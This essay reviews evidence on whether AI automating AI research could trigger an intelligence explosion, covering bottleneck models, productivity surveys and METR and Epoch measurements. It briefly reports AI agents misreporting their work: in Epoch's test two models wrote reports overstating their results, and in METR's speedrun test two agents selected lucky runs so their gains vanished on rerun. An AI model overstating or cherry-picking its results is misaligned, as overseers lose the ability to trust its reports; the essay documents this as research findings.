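Several experiments could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how much progress depends on compute by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the researchers with AI agents, which would be cheaper, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Developers could also repeat the ablation experiments at several much larger sizes, and include training data, to see which gains remain when compute stays fixed. A company could estimate the value of an ECI point by giving a new model to half its teams a few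 weeks before the rest and comparing their results.

AI companies already have some of the other missing numbers. Outsiders have few reliable figures for the compute used to train models since 2024, so even the pace of software progress is uncertain. They also don't know how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues want companies to report this split because nobody can estimate *r* properly without it. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues still had no figure for the share itself. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would make AI labour a tiny part of OpenAI's research budget, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would make it one of the largest.

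## What could hold the loop back?

If *r* is above 1, AI research can keep up with its own growing difficulty, provided that nothing else runs short. At least five things might. In order of how strong the evidence is that they slow AI research, they are:

1. Tasks that AI can't do. People at the leading companies still do some of the research.
2. Easy gains running out. AI agents have improved well-studied programs and then got stuck.
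3. Compute for experiments. The main attempt to measure its importance gave two opposite answers.
4. Training data. Human text is running short, but developers have found partial replacements.
5. Work that has to happen in sequence. The reasoning is sound, but hardly anyone has measured the effect.

Even good evidence that a bottleneck exists doesn't show that it will last. The share of work that only people can do, for example, is shrinking quickly.

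### Tasks that AI can't do

Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A few such tasks can slow the whole project, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. If people still have to do 10% of the work, the project can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If AI does the rest only ten times as fast as people, the project goes just over five times as fast. But if AI learned to do half of the work still left to people, the maximum speedup would double to twenty times.

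In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The tenfold limit assumes the strongest bottlenecks, where a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. But researchers who are short of good judgment about which experiments to run can partly make up for it by running more. With the value Tadepalli uses for this kind of substitution, unlimited AI labour on 90% of tasks would raise research output about 370-fold.

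That is a ceiling, and a company can approach it only with a great deal of AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion therefore requires two versions of *r* to be above 1. The first, capability returns, is the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The second, efficiency returns, is the number of times the AI labour from a fixed stock of chips doubles for the same increase in effort.

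Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He fitted a curve to METR's measurements of how long people took to do 96 tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before, according to that curve. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. For efficiency, he divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by the leading companies' staff growth rate of 0.86 a year.

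| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations in which Tadepalli varied all the inputs. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is poor. The median capability return in the simulations is also only 2.01, well below his central estimate, because the ranges for two important inputs extend much further down than up.

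Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Whether an explosion happens depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, which published estimates put at 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning everything else in the model would remove only 24%.

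A weakness of the capability estimate is that METR's tasks are not a random sample of AI research. They had to be short enough for someone to complete while being timed, so real research may contain far more long tasks. Still, capability returns are about 1.4 with the most pessimistic value Tadepalli considers for the spread of task lengths and everything else unchanged.

The efficiency estimate is much closer to the threshold, and it counts only staff as research effort. If research effort includes compute, weighted as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI, it grew by 1.15 a year and efficiency returns fall to 0.8. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute. It also leaves out the possibility of AI with better research judgment than any person, which could make an explosion more likely.

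### Easy gains first

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the top of the tree. Let *q* be the share of apples within the robot's reach. People have put in an amount of effort *u*, and robots an amount *v*, in units that find apples equally fast. Then

$$\text{share of apples left} = q\,e^{-(u+v)} + (1-q)\,e^{-u}$$

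If *q* is 0.6 and robots do all the picking, the share left falls quickly at first but never drops below 40%. People working alone would reach 40% after 0.92 units of effort. Once one robot has picked everything it can reach, a second adds nothing, so any number of robots are worth at most 0.92 units of human effort on this tree.

Most models of the feedback loop assume that better AI permanently speeds up research. In this model, each new generation of agents brings a one-time jump, and then progress returns to the human pace until a more capable generation arrives. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to be smoother than that, partly because companies release new models so often and partly because each human discovery creates some easy follow-up work for agents.

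Their best evidence is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new method of adjusting the model's weights called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and companies have since used it in very large models. Two of the AI contributions used standard programming tricks and saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. Agents did better in a similar test by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Over two days, his agent tried about 700 changes to a training program he had already tuned by hand, and kept about 20 that together made it 11% faster. Karpathy said the gains were real but the work was not groundbreaking research.

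Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that agents in March 2026 could improve a leading algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. That is probably too low for today's agents. The mathematician Terence Tao had described AI in mathematics in much the same way, as solving the easiest of a long list of problems, with fifty-odd solved and about 600 to go. The Unique Games proof that OpenAI released in October went further. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that it introduces a completely new kind of code. The apple-picking model allows for this, since new generations can reach higher branches. But a computer can check a proof much more easily than it can check whether a training method works at full scale, so AI may progress faster in mathematics than in AI research.

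In this model, the loop sustains itself only if agents whose time horizon has doubled can find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. That depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just out of reach, which nobody knows. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents will find plenty in the tools and instructions that surround a model, where tests are cheap, and fewer in pretraining, where tests are expensive and slow.

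The loop could also run for a while and then fade. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the research productivity that an improvement adds with the productivity lost because the next improvement is harder. If the ratio of gain to loss is above 1, gains compound from one generation of AI to the next, much as neutrons multiplied in Fermi's reactor. As an approach to AI nears its limits, the ratio falls below 1 and the compounding ends. A major new approach could restart it.

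Burtsev also describes how several companies could sustain a loop that none could sustain alone. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's. Either company's progress would fade in isolation, but together they reach 1.1. Secrecy at the leading companies weakens this effect, although people still take ideas with them when they change jobs.

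### Compute for experiments

A company with a million automated researchers and the same chips as before would have far more ideas than it could test. How much this matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The table shows how research output changes when the number of researchers rises and compute stays fixed, if both are equally important to begin with.

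| σ | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times the research | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if σ is below 1, better software can't cause an explosion with a fixed number of chips unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI labour, which hardly anyone believes.

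They estimated σ from what companies bought, assuming that each company gets its research done as cheaply as it can. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee. A company that can't will carry on much as before. In symbols,

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where *K* is research compute, *L* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of compute. If σ is 2, a doubling of wages relative to compute prices makes compute per employee four times as large. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each year of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that a software intelligence explosion could get around a shortage of compute.

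However, an experiment may have to be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, replacing a company's raw compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

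The opposite answers come from the same purchases. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, the largest models need 100 times as much of it, and companies respond by spending a larger share of their budgets on compute. If we count raw compute, they are spending more on something that got cheaper, which suggests that it is a good replacement for staff. If we count frontier-sized experiments, they are spending more on something that became 10 times as expensive relative to wages, which suggests that they can't do without it.

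Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this assumption is especially bad for the frontier-experiment estimate, because it implies that the number of such experiments never changed. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. It also changed completely when they added training compute to the equation, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

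The most promising way around the bottleneck is to learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-sized result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full size. Developers already make some such predictions from very small models. But a one-off gain doesn't remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model, so automated researchers would have to keep getting better at making these predictions. Small experiments would also miss some inventions, because an invention's advantage can grow with scale, as the transformer's does. Chan and colleagues point out that greater algorithmic efficiency doesn't solve the problem by itself either, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and full-sized training runs in the same proportion.

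Or a company can buy more chips, though the explosion would then no longer be driven purely by software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, but they also note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Training data

Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. Developers also pay experts to write training examples, but people may struggle to write useful ones for a model that is better than they are.

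A shortage of text is most serious for a company that keeps training larger models. In a software intelligence explosion the chips stay the same, so the effect of a shortage depends on the kind of software progress. A method that lets the same chips process twice as much text needs twice as much of it, unlike a method that learns more from each page. *Algorithmic progress in language models* argued that most progress has let models learn more from the same data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the researcher Beren Millidge disagrees and thinks most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data.

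If Millidge is right, the loop depends on whether AI systems can produce better data themselves. They already do this in mathematics and coding, where models learn from their own successful attempts. AI agents could also write new problems and the programs that check the answers. Filtering bad pages out of existing internet text, by contrast, probably gives only a one-time gain.

AI research suits this method fairly well, so a lack of data hinders the feedback loop less than it hinders progress in subjects such as biology.

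### Work that has to happen in sequence

Trammell shows that a company can't skip most of the research by trying everything at once, however many chips it has. Even if each weight in a model with 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the equipment needed to store them all.

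Researchers often choose their next experiment based on the result of the last one. If a project needs 20 experiments that take two weeks each, and each design depends on the previous result, it will take 40 weeks however many researchers work on it. They could run the experiments for every possible outcome at the same time, but the number needed grows quickly. With just two possible results per experiment, running ten steps at once takes 1,023 experiments instead of ten.

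*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes Amdahl's law, the general rule that the part of a job that has to happen in order sets a hard limit on how much parallel work can speed it up. Some problems seem to consist almost entirely of that part, so faster chips help with them but adding more chips doesn't. For example, to find out what a complicated physical system will do, a computer may have to calculate every moment from the one before.

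Another limit is that a million copies of one model working together share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this eventually by training copies in different ways, since neural networks are much easier to change than brains.

Some limit certainly exists, but nobody knows whether a company would reach it with a thousand automated researchers or a billion. Trammell himself concludes that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, and that these limits mainly make its timing harder to predict. The length of training runs similarly limits the loop's speed.

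### Narrow and broad acceleration

The feedback loop could also work and still affect the world much less than people expect. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue, so a model could become superhuman at making training programs faster without getting much better at running a hospital.

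Progress in broad capabilities accelerates only if the time per doubling of algorithmic efficiency falls by a larger factor than the capability each doubling adds. Suppose three successive doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months, so that research on algorithms is clearly accelerating. If they add 9, 3 and 1 points to some measure of broad capability, broad progress still slows from 0.75 points a month to 0.5 and then to 0.33.

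Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer, which includes mathematics, games, much of programming and AI research. Even a narrow acceleration could therefore affect many fields. AI might solve one long-standing mathematical problem after another while messier kinds of work changed slowly.

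Even the narrow acceleration might come in spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. If a training process has two stages that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making that stage a hundred times as efficient would lower the total only to $50.5 million. Progress is fast at first and then almost stops until AI learns to improve the other stage. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's maximum speed can at most double its speed on that chip.

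These spurts would make the early signs of an explosion hard to interpret, since a few months of rapid acceleration might mean only that AI had become good at one stage. But narrow progress can also lead to broad progress. A system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn a new job from a few examples while doing it, which would make them better at almost everything, including running a hospital.

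## How much AI research do AI systems do today, and is progress accelerating?

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. This doesn't show that they speed up research, because writing code may not be what limits it. Even if research does speed up, progress may not, because each advance tends to be harder to find than the last. Capabilities can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI labour, such as an unusually large training run. People often confuse figures for how much work AI does, how much it speeds up research, and how fast AI is progressing.

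### The work AI does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits in early 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure measures only the share of lines Claude wrote, not who decided what the code should do, who checked it, or whether it mattered.

Chan and colleagues cite a more demanding measure, also from Anthropic. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Suppose that this work would have taken staff 26% of their time, and that AI now does it instantly. If nothing else changed, research would go

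$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. Staff also use AI for the other 74%, so the total effect should be larger, but a quarter of the work is a long way from a quarter of the way to an explosion.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the humans. This ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. An agent might take an hour to do what a person does in five minutes, or the reverse, and four agents might all try the same idea.

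The spending figures are more informative. The median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used over $7,000 each. The average must therefore be at least

$$0.1 \times \$7{,}000 + 0.4 \times \$600 = \$940$$

a day. At $150 an hour, a person costs $1,200 a day. OpenAI's researchers probably cost a good deal more than that, and the company pays less than its customers do for computing. Still, AI labour is clearly no longer a rounding error in its research budget, which Cunningham and colleagues' earlier figures had left open.

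People still make most of the decisions. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning, although every category had grown since January. Staff say that agents are especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has ended the sessions to work on other improvements. Agents need more help on longer tasks. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

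Anthropic similarly reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to work on. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

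To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would do next. Claude Opus 4.5 chose better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%, though the judge was another copy of Claude. A model that chooses better than people when they go wrong may still have worse judgement overall, so only the improvement between models means much.

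### Eight times the code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to use the figure to estimate the actual gain, but some of his colleagues reject his assumptions.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, if code output rises by a factor *M* and coding took up a share β of the time, a researcher's total output rises by

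$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The answer hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking about results, because researchers choose how to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, they will spend less time coding as it gets faster. An eightfold rise in code output then means AI must have made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup explains the same output.

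| How well code substitutes for other work | Implied speedup in coding | Time now spent coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The eightfold figure also rules out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. With such a bottleneck, even if coding were instant, people could at most double the time they spend on other work, and therefore the amount of code they produce.

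All this assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In an early METR experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very rough. Adjusting for that reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4 times and the gain in output to around 2 times. People also ask AI for things they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents at work and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. Writing code with AI is also fun, so people may do more of it than their research requires. Kwa's central estimate after considering these problems is 2.5 times.

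### Asking people and timing them

There is good evidence that researchers don't know how much faster AI makes them. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

That trial used the tools of early 2025, and its result no longer describes current ones. In a follow-up with later tools, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less. The true speedups are probably larger, because many developers avoided taking part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial tended to miss the cases where AI helped most. METR considers the results only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

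The remaining evidence comes from surveys. In METR (2026), technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. The value figure is the better guide because some of the faster work, such as making extra charts, may have little value. Looking back, the same workers put the value multiplier for March 2025 at 1.3. At about that time, the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI than without it, although they were a different group doing different work. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than other respondents.

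The figure of 4 times comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams in March 2026, which Anthropic also reported in the system card (the technical and safety report) for Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI on projects they would have done anyway. This wording is meant to exclude unnecessary work that people do only because they have AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR notes that in a separate survey in the system card, only 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on the tools around it.

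In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company for counting a missing answer in an earlier survey as a negative one. METR recommended larger samples and more finely graded answers.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

The Mythos Preview system card says that AI's contribution fell "well short" of doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress. This is compatible with a large gain for each researcher, because progress also depends on compute. Kwa uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

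$$\text{speed of progress} = (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute})^{0.45}$$

If compute stays the same, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress 1.8 times as fast. They would need to be 3.5 times as productive to make progress twice as fast.

The exponent is a guess, and others guess very differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's statement that a doubling would need about ten times the gains it had observed.

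| Estimate | Productivity gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula, as used by Kwa | 3.5 times |
| Redwood Research's guess | about 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | about 8 times |
| Anthropic's statement | about 40 times |

If staff really were four times as productive, progress would be 2.1 times as fast by the formula in the top row, but only about 1.3 times as fast if the bottom row is right and the relationship has the same shape. Anthropic's figure seems too pessimistic to me, since progress ought to more than double in speed if every researcher does the work of 40. But nobody has measured how much a productivity gain speeds up progress, and that matters as much as the size of the gain.

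### Research with nobody steering

AI systems could contribute much more if agents could do research alone. Anthropic's best example is an experiment on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers compared the weak supervisor's own performance with that of a strong model trained on correct answers, and scored each method by the share of the gap it closed. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute.

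The agents thought of every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring system, so the agents could find out at any time whether an idea had worked. The method they found also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Agents have done much worse when success was harder to define. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the resulting papers and rejected both. Two papers are a tiny sample, and these researchers may have favoured their own approach. Still, the agents failed at the part of the work that productivity figures capture least well, because counting lines of code and completed experiments doesn't show whether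 a paper answers its question, which takes an expert to judge.

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a more exact test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models wrote reports that overstated their results, which is a serious problem if nobody has time to check their work. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully match the human method, even though they already had information about it.

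The test is slightly biased against the models, because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had worked. Most ideas fail when human researchers try them, and a typical researcher given the same budget might also have ended up with 2%. But the field advances through the few ideas that work, so an automated researcher has to be able to produce those too.

METR has proposed comparing AI agents with people by "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which an agent and a human make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the human does on larger ones. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two regular contestants said in interviews that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour.

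METR then gave six agents a record-holding program from March 2026 and let them spend more than $10,000 on improving it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs, because the agents had been selecting lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000, which buys a speedup of about 1.2% at the human rate.

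This is low for a contest whose human entrants have cut the time by more than 95%, and it fits the apple-picking model, in which agents quickly take the easy gains and then stop. The agents' tools were inefficient, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs. METR doubts that better tools would change the largest improvement much. The test also leaves out people and agents working together, which is how nearly all AI research now happens. These models are no longer the best, but the newest ones still have similar trouble outside benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in a November 2026 test on real tasks from Epoch's office, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

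### How fast is the time horizon doubling?

AI systems' capabilities are easier to track than how much research they do. The most popular measure of capabilities is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, but people quote very different doubling times for it.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | Long-run trend from 2019 |
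| 131 days | 6.9 times | Since 2023 |
| 4 months | 8 times | Anthropic's figure for recent models |
| 3.5 months | 11 times | 2024 and 2025 |

Most of the difference comes from the starting date. Growth sped up in 2024, so a trend line that begins earlier averages slow years with fast ones. METR also changed its set of tasks in early 2026, which shifted the estimates for some models. The choice of models matters a lot too, because there are so few. Anthropic illustrates the trend with three of its own: Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months in the first of those years and every 4 months in the second, so Anthropic's examples, taken alone, show progress slowing down.

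Models are also nearing the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. A few days earlier, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

### The speedup of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves to the early data and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity in a finite time.

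Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained their models for conditions like those. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

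If AI were speeding up its own development, the curve of AI progress should keep getting steeper. A new training method would instead change the slope once, and the trend would then continue in a straight line. Epoch AI found this second pattern, but several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data can't rule out a feedback loop.

Epoch AI dates the speedup to April 2024 for the ECI, when growth rose by 90%, and to October 2024 for the time horizon, when it rose by 40%. AI was still writing very little of Anthropic's code when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, so AI systems doing research did not cause the 2024 speedup. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis on LessWrong's mirror site GreaterWrong, attributes about two extra years of progress at the old rate to reinforcement learning, without any faster growth in compute. It predicts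 a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that method's easy gains run out.

Mythos Preview seemed to contradict that forecast. It scored far above the trend on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it came with the next model, Opus 4.6. That is a 1.9-fold or 4.3-fold acceleration, and either figure depends mostly on Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was back within about a point of the old trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Mythos Preview may simply have had an unusually large amount of training compute, and that Anthropic could not keep increasing compute at that rate.

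### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well its base models, before any post-training, predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. If a model gives the correct next fragment a probability *p*, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*. The model's loss *L* is the average over many fragments, and its perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments.

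METR analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

This is surprising because loss normally falls more slowly as it nears its floor. If loss starts 0.8 above its floor and each tenfold increase in compute halves that gap, the first increase lowers loss by 0.4, the second by 0.2 and the third by 0.1. Steady growth in compute should therefore have produced a slowdown. OpenAI must have found much better methods or data, or increased its training compute far faster than before.

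Outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed, but AI labour is unlikely to have started the acceleration. OpenAI says that its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and that the agents' total running time didn't exceed human working time until June. Models ready early in the year came from research done mostly in 2025. OpenAI also suggests that the largest effect is still to come, saying that AI could conceivably produce many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics.

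Loss is an imperfect measure of ability, although OpenAI later proposed using it to set limits on AI. Loss leaves out everything a model gains in post-training, including the reasoning that seems to have caused the 2024 speedup. And if a company has concentrated on coding, its models may have improved faster at predicting code than at predicting anything else.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to connect AI labour with the pace of progress. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined unpublished data on models, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

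Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth on Anthropic's version of the ECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

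METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes. That largely answers Todd's worry, at least for Anthropic. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI provides 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast, and AI multiplies the pace by

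$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7$$

If the true acceleration is 1.4-fold, the same calculation gives 1.3. Kwa's estimate of 1.8, based on lines of code, is close to the higher figure. This agreement is mildly encouraging because the two methods use different data, but each method depends on a guessed number.

Readers can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup might plausibly be above 2 already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in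 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The pace can double once without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining, and a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that self-sustaining acceleration had not yet begun. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

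### "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?"

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam asked that question in the title of an essay on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026. A long-standing sceptic, he argued in 2014 that a mind twice as intelligent would probably be more than twice as hard to design, so a self-improving AI would slow down instead of taking off. After Mythos Preview was released, he used Claude to convert its score to Epoch AI's public scale. The jump looked much less impressive on that scale, though at least one of the older scores on his graph seems wrong.

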